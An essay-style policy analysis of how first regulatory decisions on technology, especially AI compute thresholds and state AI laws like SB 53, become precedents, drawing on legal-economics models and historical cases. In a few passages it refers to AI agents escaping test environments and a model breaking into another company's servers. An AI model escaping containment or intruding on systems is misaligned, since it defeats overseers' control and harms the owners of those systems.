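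Section 230 was part of the Communications Decency Act, which was mainly meant to keep indecent material away from children. The Supreme Court struck down the act's central bans in 1997 but left Section 230 alone because nobody had challenged it. Later that year, a federal appeals court decided in *Zeran v. America Online* that the section protected a company from liability for a defamatory post even after someone had told the company about it. Other courts followed this broad reading, and it mattered as much as the statute's text.

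Section 230 has survived because large companies built their businesses on it and would lose a great deal without it. Its wording also wasn't tied to the technology of the time, since "interactive computer service" covers a 1996 message board and a modern video platform equally well. And its critics disagree about what should replace it. In 2020 both Donald Trump and Joe Biden called for its repeal, Trump because he thought platforms removed too much and Biden because he thought they left too much up. Congress has made one major exception, for sex trafficking, in 2018.

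### Why the encryption controls ended

US officials had long treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes. In the early 1990s, companies could generally export mass-market software only if its secret keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. Netscape therefore made one browser for Americans and one with weaker encryption for everyone else. In 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit key in eight days by trying possible keys on borrowed computers.

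In 1996 the government put most encryption under the Commerce Department's export rules and let some companies export products with 56-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the work of guessing a key, so these were about 65,000 times harder to break than 40-bit keys. But in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in under three days. In January 2000 the department allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length after a technical review.

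Faster computers had made the limits on encryption exports indefensible, but officials might have responded to that alone by only raising them. Foreign competitors also sold stronger products, so the limits cost American companies sales and did little to keep strong encryption from other countries. Privacy groups joined the companies in opposing the controls, and a federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that encryption source code was protected speech. The court later withdrew that ruling to reconsider the case, but by then officials had reason to fear they would lose.

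Like the old encryption key limits, the 10^26 compute threshold is a fixed number in a fast-moving field. Companies fought to remove the key limits because outdated limits lost them sales. They have less reason to complain about an outdated compute threshold, since it frees them from duties, so becoming outdated could make the threshold last longer.

### Precedent as capital that loses value

These are only two cases, and they point in opposite directions. Courts offer far more data. The economist William Landes and the law professor Richard Posner proposed in *Legal Precedent* (1976) that a society's precedents are a kind of capital that provides information about what the law requires. Judges add to this capital by deciding cases, and it loses value as conditions change. For example, a ruling about colliding horse-drawn wagons is less useful once people drive cars.

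In their notation, the stock of precedent in one period is L(t) = I(t−1) + (1 − δ)L(t−1), where I(t−1) is the precedent judges created in the previous period and δ is the share of the old stock's value lost each period. By the same arithmetic, a first decision's total influence depends heavily on how fast it fades. If its influence shrinks by 10% a year, the total is ten times the first year's influence, but if it halves each year, the total is only twice the first year's.

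Landes and Posner recorded the citations in 658 federal appeals court decisions from 1974 and 1975. The median age of the cited cases was 9.8 years for Supreme Court cases and 4.3 years for other courts' cases. If courts had produced the same number of precedents every year, these medians would fit a loss in value of about 7% a year for Supreme Court cases and 15% for the others. The true loss was probably smaller for the other courts, because they had been producing a growing number of precedents each year, which lowers the average age of citations even if old cases keep their value.

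The average ages were much higher than the medians, at 19.1 years for Supreme Court cases and 9.9 for the others. A constant 15% loss would have produced an average of about six years. Most cited cases were fairly recent, but courts continued to cite a few old ones for decades.

Landes and Posner expected general precedents to last longer than specific ones. A broad principle of liability can apply to new technology, but a ruling that railways must post flagmen at certain crossings becomes useless when the crossings change. They also expected new legislation to make precedents obsolete faster. By both standards, the 10^26 threshold should become obsolete quickly, since it is extremely specific and legislators are actively working on AI.

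Illinois still enacted the number in July 2026, the same year most new Claude models fell below it. Landes and Posner used citations to measure a precedent's usefulness, and judges probably stop citing most rulings that no longer help them. Legislators, however, can keep copying a number that no longer serves its purpose, because they may not know that it doesn't.

Black and Spriggs (2013), in *The Citation and Depreciation of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent*, measured fading more directly by tracking how often courts cited Supreme Court cases as the cases aged. Between a case's first and twentieth years, citations fell by about 81% in the Supreme Court and 85% in the appeals courts, or roughly 8 to 10% a year if the decline was steady. Few of the characteristics they tested, including features of the opinions and the judges' ideology, had much effect on the pace, so it is hard to predict which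 first decisions will last, even in a field with far more data than AI law.

### Which parts outlive a reversal?

When officials or courts end a decision, they usually end only some of its parts:

| Decision | What ended | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Developers' duty to report to the federal government | The 10^26 threshold, and the AI Safety Institute under a new name |
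| Communications Decency Act | The main bans on indecent material | Section 230 |
| Encryption export limits | Limits on key length for most products | Government review of some encryption products, and weak keys in old software |
| AI diffusion rule | Worldwide chip licensing, before companies had to comply | The claim that export law can reach model weights |

Numbers and definitions survive easily because drafters can copy them even from a text that has no legal force. Legal tools survive if they rest on a law that remains in force. The Commerce Department could restrict Fable 5 in 2026 because it still had the power to send "is informed" letters, whatever had happened to particular chip rules. Institutions can survive because a new administration may find them useful. The AI Safety Institute, which officials set up just after Biden's order, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation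 and helped test Anthropic's safeguards.

Duties on companies are more fragile. They need an authority to enforce them, and the companies have a reason to want them removed. The reporting duty in Biden's executive order, for example, ended when the order was revoked.

The safeguards around a number are also easily lost. The 10^26 threshold lost its temporary status when it passed from the White House to California, and then lost the clause covering models with similar performance. Each drafter had reasons for what to leave out, but the omissions left the number with much less protection against becoming outdated than it had at first.

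The encryption limits left a similar problem in software. Programmers had added support for weak keys so that they could export their products, and much of that code remained after the government abandoned the limits in 2000. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the weak keys, an attack known as FREAK.

### Remembered cases are mostly the lasting ones

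A list of famous first decisions on technology makes such decisions look more durable than they are, because those that last are easier to remember. Section 230 is easy to find because it is still in force and people still argue about it. Far fewer people remember the Child Online Protection Act of 1998, a second attempt to keep harmful material from children, which never took effect because courts blocked it.

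The same bias affects the 10^26 threshold, which is easy to trace because it survived. Biden's order also set a lower threshold for biological models and a separate one for data centres, and neither appears in SB 53. State legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024 alone, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and most left no trace in later law.

A fairer test would list first decisions when officials make them and then follow all of them. A small version is possible for the US federal government. The 2022 chip controls are still in force after several revisions. Biden's order, the control on model weights and the control on Anthropic's models all ended or went unenforced within 15 months, although each left something that later officials could use. All four decisions are still prominent enough to come to mind, so a complete list would probably contain more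 failures.

Counting citations has the same weakness. Landes and Posner worked backwards from recent decisions, so precedents that nobody cited never entered their data. They also recognised the opposite error, that a precedent might settle a question so clearly that nobody litigates it again, and a citation count would miss its influence. They thought such cases were rare. Black and Spriggs avoided part of the problem by following Supreme Court cases forward in time. But the Court chooses its cases and tends to pick important questions, so the ordinary first decision of an agency or a state legislature may well fade faster.

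## How much investigation does a first decision deserve?

An official about to make a first decision can study it for longer, but this takes money and time. The extra study is worthwhile if it is likely enough to prevent a serious mistake, and a mistake does more harm when other governments copy it.

### A rule for when to investigate

These considerations fit into one inequality. Officials should investigate when

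p × r × (L0 + sum of q × (1 − k) × L) > c + D

- p is the chance of getting the decision wrong without investigating, and r is the share of that chance that investigating removes.
- L0 is the direct loss from an error. L is the loss when a later decision repeats it, and the sum covers every later decision that might.
- q is how much the first decision raises the chance that a later one matches it. Matches that would have happened anyway don't count.
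- k is the chance that whoever copies the decision fixes the error.
- c is the cost of investigating, and D is the harm from the delay.

Suppose an official has a 30% chance of being wrong, and investigating would halve it. An error causes a loss of 10 wherever it occurs, investigating uses resources worth 4, and delay does no harm. If nobody copies the decision, investigating prevents an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.5, which is less than 4, so it isn't worthwhile. Now suppose five other governments might each copy the decision with probability q = 0.6. Their expected loss from an error is 5 × 0.6 × 10 = 30, so investigating prevents 0.15 × (10 + 30) = 6 and is worthwhile. But if each copier has an even chance of fixing the error, investigating prevents only 0.15 × (10 + 15) = 3.75, and the official should go ahead without it.

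The answer reverses twice, although the decision is the same, because it depends on q and k, the hardest terms to estimate. Counting similar laws overstates q if governments arrived at them independently. Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008), in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, found that much of the accepted evidence of diffusion could have come from governments that learned only from their own experience. Gilardi (2010) thought a similar conclusion was perhaps too pessimistic but agreed that the evidence was usually ambiguous. If half of the apparent copying in the example would have happened anyway, q falls to 0.3, and investigating again prevents only 3.75.

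There is better evidence that k can be close to zero. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation*, recounts how ten other states copied California's Fair Trade Law of 1931 word for word, including two serious typographical errors. But k can vary within a single law. New York and Illinois both shortened SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents but kept its narrow definition of an incident. It takes a legislator more work to see what a definition leaves out than to see that 15 days is long.

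The rule treats an investigation as a single step, though officials can usually investigate in stages. Suppose the investigation in the original example has two stages. The first costs 1 and removes 40% of the chance of error, and the second costs 3 and removes another 10%. With five likely copiers and no corrections, the first stage prevents 4.8 in expected harm and the second only 1.2, so the official should stop after the first. High precedent value therefore doesn't always justify a long study. A short one can be worthwhile even if nobody copies the decision, since the first stage would still prevent 1.2, which is more than it costs.

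The rule also leaves out the benefit to governments that reject the first decision but can still use the research behind it. For example, anyone can use the report that California's working group published in 2025.

### Decisions that restrict later ones

George Washington wrote in a January 1790 letter that almost anything he did as president might become a precedent, and that he was anxious to get each new arrangement right. *Learning While Setting Precedents* (Chen and Eraslan, 2020) quotes the letter at the start and uses a mathematical model to explain when such anxiety is useful.

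In their model, one decision-maker faces a series of cases that differ in one respect, such as the length of a clause that stops an employee from joining a competitor. Clauses up to some length are good for society and longer ones are harmful, but the decision-maker doesn't know the cut-off. In each period a case arrives at random, and the decision-maker can either pay a fixed cost to learn the cut-off exactly or make a ruling based on a guess. A wrong ruling does more harm the further the case is from the cut-off.

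Past rulings set two limits, the longest clause permitted so far and the shortest one banned. If precedent is not binding, the decision-maker can ignore both. If it is binding, the decision-maker must permit any clause shorter than the longest one permitted and ban any clause longer than the shortest one banned, even after an investigation has revealed that the earlier ruling was wrong.

Under either system, only cases near the middle are worth investigating, because the right answer for a very short or very long clause is fairly clear. In one of Chen and Eraslan's numerical examples, cases lie on a line from 0 to 1, the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, and investigating counts as a loss of 0.1. Guessing loses only 0.075 on average even in the hardest case, at 0.5, so no case is worth investigating for its own sake. But the result of an investigation also settles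 every later case. By their equations, a decision-maker who values next period's losses at 95% of today's, and is free to ignore past rulings, should investigate any case between about 0.31 and 0.69.

Binding precedent widens this range at first, because a wrong guess would restrict later rulings as well as the current one. The range narrows as rulings accumulate, and in this example it eventually disappears, because fewer cases remain open and an investigation may reveal mistakes that the decision-maker is no longer allowed to correct.

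A simpler version, with only two kinds of case, makes the trade-off easier to see. Suppose AI developers ask a regulator for either a two-week or a three-month extension on a safety report, and the two requests are equally common. The longest harmless extension may be under two weeks, somewhere between the two, or over three months, with equal probability. A regulator who had to guess would grant two weeks and refuse three months. A harmful two-week extension costs 3, refusing a harmless three-month one costs 6, and a loss in the next period counts for 90% as much as a loss today. If a two-week request arrives first, Chen and Eraslan's method gives these results:

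| Cost of investigating | Regulator free to change course | Expected loss from wrong rulings | Regulator bound by past rulings | Expected loss from wrong rulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Investigates at once | 0 | Investigates at once | 0 |
| 12 | Waits for a three-month request | 1.8 | Investigates at once | 0 |
| 15 | Waits for a three-month request | 1.8 | Never investigates | 14.5 |
| 16 | Never investigates | 14.5 | Never investigates | 14.5 |

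When investigating has a cost of 12, binding precedent improves the rulings, because a regulator who can't take back the first extension has to find out whether it is safe. At a cost of 15, binding precedent makes the rulings much worse. The regulator grants the first request without investigating, and by the time a three-month request arrives, investigating is worth less because it can no longer change how the regulator treats two-week requests. Chen and Eraslan prove more generally that binding precedent improves rulings when the cost of investigating is low relative to the importance of the decisions, and worsens them when it is high.

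Their measure of welfare counts only the losses from wrong rulings. It leaves out the cost of investigating, on the assumption that the rest of society doesn't bear it, but taxpayers do bear that cost when a public agency investigates. With it included, the total in the second row is 12 for the regulator bound by precedent and about 11.6 for the free one, so the advantage of binding precedent disappears. The decision-maker in the model always prefers not to be bound.

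Governments aren't bound by each other's AI laws, but Chen and Eraslan's argument applies even without a formal rule, as long as reversing course has some drawback, such as the embarrassment of treating two similar companies differently in public. They suggest that, for this reason, publishing decisions encourages more careful first ones. The US Commerce Department's "is informed" letters are confidential, and the White House has kept its framework for reviewing new models secret. An official who works in private can treat the next company differently without explaining why, and so has less reason to get the first case right.

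The argument also assumes that officials care about the future. Chen and Eraslan consider a case in which each period has a new decision-maker who cares only about the decision at hand. Binding precedent then produces no extra investigation and only preserves errors. This is a serious problem when the decision-maker is a governor with a year left in office or a cabinet secretary who may leave sooner.

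### When copying is reasonable

If investigating costs money, officials shouldn't investigate every new case. In *A Theory of Rational Jurisprudence* (2010; revised version published 2012), Baker and Mezzetti work out which cases a sensible court would investigate and which it would settle by following an earlier ruling. Their court also faces cases on a line with an unknown cut-off, but an investigation reveals only whether the case at hand is acceptable.

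In one of their examples, a court has held a landowner liable after preschool children got through a badly maintained fence and hurt themselves in a sand pit. If a six-year-old is later hurt in the same way, the court can safely copy its earlier ruling. If the next victims are drunken teenagers, the earlier ruling is a much weaker guide to who should be responsible, and the court should look at the facts afresh.

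Suppose the court knows the right answer at both ends of a range and nothing about the cases in between. If the burden of investigating is a quarter of the harm from an error, a court that ignores the future will copy the nearest known answer in the outer quarter at each end and investigate the middle half. However small the burden of investigating is, the court will still copy near the ends, because it would almost never find a mistake so close to a known answer.

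A first investigation can justify roughly three times the cost when a court considers how its findings will be used in later cases. A court that ignores the future will not investigate if the cost is more than half the loss from an error. A forward-looking court that counts each period's losses at 90% of the previous period's will begin investigating at a cost of up to about 1.6 times the loss from an error.

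Even this court may stop investigating before it knows the cut-off. If the burden of an investigation equals the harm from an error, the court stops once the range of doubt has shrunk to about 44% of its original size, and accepts some wrong rulings after that. It will also treat some nearly identical cases differently, because what it learns from one case changes its best guess about others. Baker and Mezzetti think the better rules justify this. An AI company that received the stricter treatment would probably call it favouritism, and if the agency had published no reasons, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the cause was favouritism or learning.

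On this account, New York and Illinois were not careless to copy much of SB 53, since they were regulating the same companies within a year of California. Reusing the 10^26 threshold in 2026 is harder to defend, because better algorithms had changed which models it covered.

### What one case reveals about others

Both models assume that a single cut-off separates acceptable cases from harmful ones, which may not be true of AI models. One of Newsom's objections to SB 1047 was that a small, specialised model might be more dangerous than a huge one. If he was right, no single level of computation can separate acceptable models from harmful ones.

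Callander and Clark (2017), in *Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World*, drop this assumption. In their model, the right answer rises and falls unpredictably as the facts change, although nearby cases tend to have similar answers. A higher court can discover the right answer to any case it chooses to hear. Lower courts then estimate the answers to other cases from the nearest known case on each side, giving more weight to the closer one.

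Their formulas show why the first case in a new area leaves so much open. If a court has settled two cases 10 units apart, the uncertainty about the right answer between them (measured as a variance) is 0.9 at one unit from either case and 2.5 at the midpoint. Ten units beyond the last settled case it is 10, and it keeps growing with distance. The first law on frontier AI has no second settled case to limit this uncertainty, so a legislator who extends it to models unlike those its drafters had in mind is mostly guessing.

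Callander and Clark also ask which case a court should hear if it has time for only one. The best choice is the case whose answer would prevent the most harm across all the similar cases that other courts will decide. That case is almost never the closest call or the most unusual one, but lies somewhere between them. In a close call, both possible rulings may have similar consequences, so an error does little harm. In an unusual case, the details may be uncertain but the ruling obvious. Their example is a new imaging device that lets the police see inside a home. A court may not know exactly how intrusive the device is and still be sure that it needs limits.

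An AI regulator with the staff for one thorough evaluation could choose in the same way. A more typical model may be a better choice than the most notorious one, because what the regulator learns will apply to a dozen others. The most notorious model is a poor choice if its problems come from something unusual about it.

### How well do these models fit AI?

The three models describe courts or similar bodies, and frontier AI differs from them in at least three ways.

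Many governments make these decisions, and they have different goals. Chen and Eraslan consider a series of officials who share the same goals and pass on their findings. Each is tempted to leave investigation to someone else, but binding precedent still encourages more of it early on. If the officials disagree, an early one may deliberately rule too far in one direction to constrain successors. Governments that can ignore each other avoid that problem, but one with different goals may copy a provision and leave out whatever made it work. Biden's order called for regular updates to its threshold, and the states that reused the number made it harder to change.

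The right answer also changes. All three models assume a fixed truth that one investigation can uncover, and Chen and Eraslan say their model doesn't capture the harm that binding precedent does when views shift. In the worked example, suppose a finding stays accurate long enough to help only the first two of the five copiers. Investigating then prevents 0.15 × 22 = 3.3, which is less than it costs. This weakens the case for studying exactly where a compute threshold should be, but not the case for studying who should be able to change it and how quickly, because that answer will still be useful after the number is out of date.

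Finally, some evidence appears only once people use a technology. A court can order more briefs and witnesses, but no expert panel in 2025 could have studied how 2026's AI agents would behave in a badly secured test environment. This lowers r. If investigating could remove only a fifth of the chance of error, it would prevent 2.4 in the example, even with five likely copiers who fix nothing. The next section discusses the remaining option, which is to decide early and correct later.

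But officials can also blame missing evidence for mistakes that careful reading would have caught, such as the gap in SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. In 2025 a drafter could have asked whether the definition covered a model that escaped and broke into another company's servers without injuring anyone. Answering that question required an afternoon of imaginative thought, not data from 2026, and the broader definition in SB 1047 was already available for comparison. So r can be high for flaws in a law's wording even when it is low for predictions about the technology.

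### Who pays for the first investigation?

In the worked example, investigating prevents a loss of 6, of which 1.5 would fall on the government that investigates and 4.5 on the five governments that might copy its decision. A government that cares only about its own residents will therefore not spend 4 on the investigation, although the six governments together would gain from it. It would find the investigation worthwhile only if it valued losses elsewhere at more than half as much as its own.

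The copiers could solve this by contributing to the investigation. Each expects to gain 0.9, so if each contributed 0.6, the first government would need to contribute only 1, and they would all gain more than they contributed. But nobody knows in advance who the copiers will be, and each can get the findings without contributing if it waits.

Economists have studied this problem mainly for governments that try out new policies, not for those that study a policy before adopting it. The US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a single state could serve as a laboratory for the rest of the country. In Strumpf's model, two regions choose between a familiar policy and an experiment. If one experiments, the other learns from the results without taking the risk, so each has a reason not to experiment. If the regions' circumstances are similar enough, a central government that counts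 the benefit to both will experiment more than they would separately. But if several experiments are available, separate governments may do better, because each learns more by trying something its neighbours haven't.

Volden, Ting and Carpenter find that fewer governments are willing to experiment when they can watch each other's experiments than when they can't, according to Wikisum's *Volden, Ting, and Carpenter*, an unsigned set of graduate students' notes on the article.

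*Risk Taking and Reelection* (Rose-Ackerman, 1980) questioned Brandeis's idea because experiments are risky for the politicians who try them. As Strumpf describes the model, voters reward politicians for doing better than their neighbours. *Trial and Error* (Bernecker, Boyer and Gathmann, 2014) suggests that such concerns mattered in US welfare reform. It found that governors with good reputations among voters experimented less, and that those with less reason to worry about re-election experimented more. If AI policy works the same way, the officials most willing to go first will often be those with the least to lose from a mistake, and there is little reason to expect them to prepare carefully.

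A first mover with enough at stake will investigate even if it ignores the effects on others. If the direct loss from an error in the example were 30 instead of 10, investigating would prevent 4.5 in losses for the first government alone, which is enough to justify the investigation. This may partly explain why California, where several leading AI companies are based, set up an expert working group in 2024. Governments are likely to investigate least relative to what is needed when a decision has a small direct effect and many possible copiers, and the threshold in Biden's order is the clearest example.

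The prospect of a national law might also encourage states to experiment more. Callander and Harstad, in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, argue that districts left to themselves choose policies their neighbours will find less useful, in order to discourage free-riding. If a central government will later impose one policy on everyone, the districts compete to have theirs chosen, which can lead to more experiments and to ones that suit other places better. States writing AI laws in 2026 had some reason to expect such a contest, because OpenAI was proposing to turn their laws into federal law. However, a state can win by writing a law that companies and Congress find acceptable, without finding out whether it is right.

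### Which signs of precedent value are visible in advance?

US federal agencies already have a rule that singles out novel decisions. Under President Clinton's 1993 executive order, a regulation counts as significant if, among other reasons, it raises "novel legal or policy issues". The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs must then review it before publication. The review can take 90 days, plus a possible 30-day extension, according to Ballotpedia's *Presidential Executive Order 12866 (Bill Clinton, 1993)*. The White House's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025) uses the same phrase in defining significant guidance, a category that includes some communications to regulated companies.

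Officials are used to judging novelty in advance, and a delay of three or four months for a novel rule is normal. But novelty is a poor measure of precedent value because it doesn't show whether anyone else faces the same question. The requirement also applies only to agencies, so it would not have covered a president's own order or a state law.

The terms of the rule suggest what else to look for. Officials could have seen each of these signs before the copying took place:

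| Sign | Effect in the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Other governments are working on the same question | Raises q | New York's legislature had passed RAISE, which awaited the governor's decision, when Newsom signed SB 53 |
| The decision-maker offers it as a model | Raises q | Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states |
| A number or definition makes sense outside its original text | Raises q | The threshold of 10^26 operations |
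| The legal authority will remain available | Adds later decisions to the sum | The "is informed" letters of August 2022 |
| Few readers can judge whether it is right | Lowers k | SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident |
| It costs nobody much at first | Lowers k, because nobody looks for errors | The 10^26 threshold, when few if any models had passed it |

The last sign, a lack of objections, is the easiest to misread. In a first decision, it can mean that an error will spread before anyone has a reason to notice it, but officials normally take it as evidence that a provision is harmless.

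The letter restricting Nvidia's H20 chip applied an existing tool to the same kind of product as before, so its precedent value added almost no reason to investigate. The decision may still have deserved a thorough investigation because of L0.

This list comes from decisions whose fate is already known. Nobody has tested its signs by scoring new decisions and waiting to see which ones others copied. The signs are also little help in predicting how long a decision will last, which Black and Spriggs found hard to do even for Supreme Court rulings. Still, informed people can sometimes predict copying, as Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum did after the veto of SB 1047, and asking a few such specialists takes little effort.

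### What this means for mixed scanning

Almost every AI decision might count as having high precedent value, which was one objection to giving all such decisions a broad review, as in Etzioni's mixed scanning. The investigation rule is stricter because a decision qualifies only if others are likely to copy it and unlikely to fix any error in it, and if studying it now would reveal that error.

Applying the test also takes time. Suppose an office faces ten first decisions. Two resemble the worked example with five likely copiers, and the other eight have no likely copiers. Investigating all ten costs 40 and prevents losses of 24. Investigating only the right two costs 8 and prevents losses of 12, a net gain of 4. The office can therefore spend at most 0.4 per decision on finding those two, a tenth of the cost of a full investigation. If it finds only one of them, the limit falls to 0.2. A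 preliminary review with its own hearings and consultants would use up the savings.

A checklist and a few phone calls could stay within that limit. They work best on individual provisions, because later officials copy parts of a decision and correct some parts more readily than others. Reviewers taking a quick look at SB 53 would have had good reason to pick out the compute threshold and the definition of a critical safety incident for closer study. They could have left the 15-day reporting deadline alone, since any state that found it too long could shorten it by changing one number.

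## When is it better to decide early and correct later?

Officials can try to avoid a lasting mistake by studying a decision first, or by acting early, watching what happens, and changing the rule if it works badly. Acting early makes most sense when delay is harmful, study would reveal little, and officials fix their errors, though their record of doing so is mixed.

### The Collingridge dilemma

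The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British Royal Commission on the motor car, whose members thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Another year of hearings would probably not have led the members to predict traffic jams or smog.

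Collingridge concluded that because predictions fail so often, decision-makers should prefer choices they can easily reverse and look hard for signs of error once they have acted.

Governments face an "evidence dilemma" over AI, a term *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* quotes from an international report on AI safety led by Yoshua Bengio. Measures taken early may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but governments that wait may be too late to reduce the risk if AI capabilities jump suddenly.

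Collingridge worried mainly about technology becoming hard to change, while the Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 also warns about bad rules becoming entrenched. In AI, the rules may become hard to change before the technology does, because developers replace their models every few months and a legislature may need years to amend a statute. Some of the technology is also hard to change, though. Nobody can recall model weights once a developer has released them, and a data centre lasts much longer than the models it runs.

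The working group argued that officials needn't wait to see harm before acting, just as nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. The comparison is weaker than it looks because physicists could calculate a bomb's effects from a well-tested theory, and AI researchers have no such theory of what the next model will do. But the lack of a theory also weakens the case for waiting, since longer study may not produce one.

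### The early internet and the Morris worm

The working group's main historical argument for acting early comes from the internet. Its designers wrote the first protocols for a small community of people who trusted each other, but researchers soon saw the danger. A 1976 article counted 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and suggested ways to improve security.

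In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself far more than he intended, and he couldn't stop it. Within a day the worm had compromised 5–10% of all connected machines. A court convicted Morris under a 1986 computer crime law, but the weaknesses he had exposed remained, and they became harder to fix as the network grew and became commercial. The working group concluded that early choices last and that the chance to legislate eventually passes.

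The case supports the first conclusion better than the second. The early choices were engineering decisions about a network that the Defense Department was paying for, so the department could have demanded better security without a new law. Nobody knows what a 1970s security law would have required, and a strict one might have kept the network small. Later fixes were also possible, though slow. The Defense Department's research agency funded an emergency response team soon after the worm, and browsers now encrypt most web traffic.

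The cost of the missed chance is also uncertain. The working group puts the annual damage to the United States at "millions of dollars" in one sentence and consumers' losses at 0.9–4.1% of GDP in the next. The second figure would be hundreds of billions of dollars or more.

California seemed to lose its chance to require AI audits and shutdown powers when Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but the incidents of 2026 gave it another. Acting after a scare leaves less time to think, however, and Newsom gave his agencies about two months. Opponents can also deliberately take away the chance to act. If the Senate had kept the ten-year moratorium that the House approved in 2025, states could have written AI laws but not enforced many of them.

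### Doing nothing also sets a precedent

When legislators leave a subject alone, courts apply older laws to it, as the working group illustrated with Morris's conviction. He was sentenced to probation, a fine and community service, which did nothing about insecure networks. A lawsuit addresses only the parties in court, and the resulting rule may depend on unusual facts. California's suit against OpenAI could likewise settle how securely developers must test models, based on whatever facts that case happens to involve.

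Inaction also lets company practice become the standard. A developer that has tested models the same way for three years can call a stricter rule a disruption. When a government refuses to act and explains why, as Newsom did, others can repeat its reasons.

However, a legislature that has done nothing still has nearly all its options, while repealing a bad law requires a majority. The argument that rejecting a bill would set a precedent can also justify too much, because supporters of any bill can make it.

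The case for deciding early is most persuasive where waiting allows something irreversible. If a government delays a rule on releasing model weights, it can't apply the rule to weights already on thousands of computers. Delaying a disclosure duty by a year loses a year of information, but the government can still impose the same duty afterwards. Officials who wait can limit the precedent this sets by explaining why they are waiting and when they will reconsider. Newsom did one of these things when he announced the working group on the day of the veto.

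### Evidence that appears only when a rule operates

Some problems with a rule are hard to find until people use it. Once it is in force, companies learn what compliance costs and officials learn what is missing from the reports they receive. The dispute over whether the EU's AI Act covers an agent that escapes from a test became urgent only because agents escaped and the Commission had powers it could use. Longer drafting might never have raised the question.

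But a rule produces little evidence if nobody collects data on it. In Israel, a campaigner complained that legislators had renewed a temporary provision on firearms "again and again without anyone collecting data", according to Shomrim's *The political turmoil*. Even good records may not show whether a rule works, because that requires a comparison with somewhere that lacks the rule. State AI laws provide a poor comparison. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028 and California doesn't, but both laws cover the same few developers. If those companies become safer, Californians will benefit too, so comparing the two states won't show whether the audits were responsible.

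### Do sunset clauses lead to real reviews?

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. Supporters hope the deadline will force legislators to check whether the rule worked.

Sunset clauses may help bills pass. Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel studied 1,025 bills from the US Congress of 2007–2009, and about 13% of those with a time limit became law, compared with 5% of the others. But temporary bills may differ from permanent ones in other ways. In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) asked 1,639 US adults about a proposed law and varied whether it had a sunset clause. The clause did not raise support overall. It made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. If legislators react the same way, a sunset clause won't necessarily win over opponents of a strict AI law.

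Outcomes at the deadline vary widely. Many US states adopted laws in the 1970s and 1980s that closed government agencies unless legislators renewed them. *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?* reports that states closed about 13% of the agencies they reviewed between 1976 and 1989, and that those closed in Texas were mostly minor. Underhill and Ayres cite a survey in which twelve states had given up the reviews, partly because of their cost and heavy lobbying. A newer study by Ryan Quandt and a co-author, covering 1963 to 2022, is more favourable, according to *New Research*, a summary by the Cicero Institute, the think tank where Quandt works. The study measures efficiency, not whether rules improved. Another summary, the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, warns that without a credible threat of expiry the dates become "symbolic deadlines".

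Under a 2003 Australian sunset law, most ordinary regulations expire after ten years. By 2017 officials had listed 2,024 for expiry. They let 413 expire, repealed 340 and replaced 462, or about 60% in total, according to figures quoted by Stephen Argument in *Is 'Sunsetting' Limping Off into the Sunset?*

Replacement didn't always involve a review, though. Nine days before a safety code for shipping expired, the employment minister reissued all 200-odd pages unchanged for two more years because a review was unfinished. The copyright regulations went better because officials, who postponed the deadline by a year, used the time to publish a draft and revise it after public comments.

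An exemption from correction can set a precedent, like any other first decision. Australia exempted some of its most important regulations from the process. In 2016 the government exempted its long and complicated migration regulations, saying that rewriting them would be too expensive. Argument, who had advised the Senate committee that examined the exemption, warned that it set a precedent. In 2017 the government exempted 17 more sets of regulations, including those on corporations.

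*New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) reports that most of the temporary Israeli laws it examined had expired, contrary to what scholars usually assume. But it found little sign that legislators used them as experiments. Temporary laws also rose from 3.5% of laws in Israel's first parliament to 15.4% in its nineteenth.

US emergency powers have the worst record of routine renewal. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress must meet every six months to consider ending it. Goitein (2024) told the Senate in *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers* that presidents had declared 79 emergencies, of which 43 were still in force. They had lasted almost ten years on average. Congress should have held more than 90 reviews, but before 2019 its members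 had introduced only one resolution to end an emergency.

Presidents issued 72 of the 79 declarations mainly to impose economic sanctions. They ended most of the others once the threat had passed. So renewal became automatic where presidents used emergency powers as an ordinary tool of foreign policy. They use export controls the same way. Presidents' restraint with the other powers was a habit rather than a legal limit, and it has since weakened. According to Lawfare, President Trump issued about as many emergency orders unrelated to sanctions in one year as any predecessor did in a whole presidency.

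### Do scheduled reviews change thresholds?

Researchers recommended regular updates to compute thresholds before any state had enacted such a threshold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed a review at least every year. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) compared two methods, a fixed number that regulators update and a number that changes according to a formula. Both the US and the EU chose the first method.

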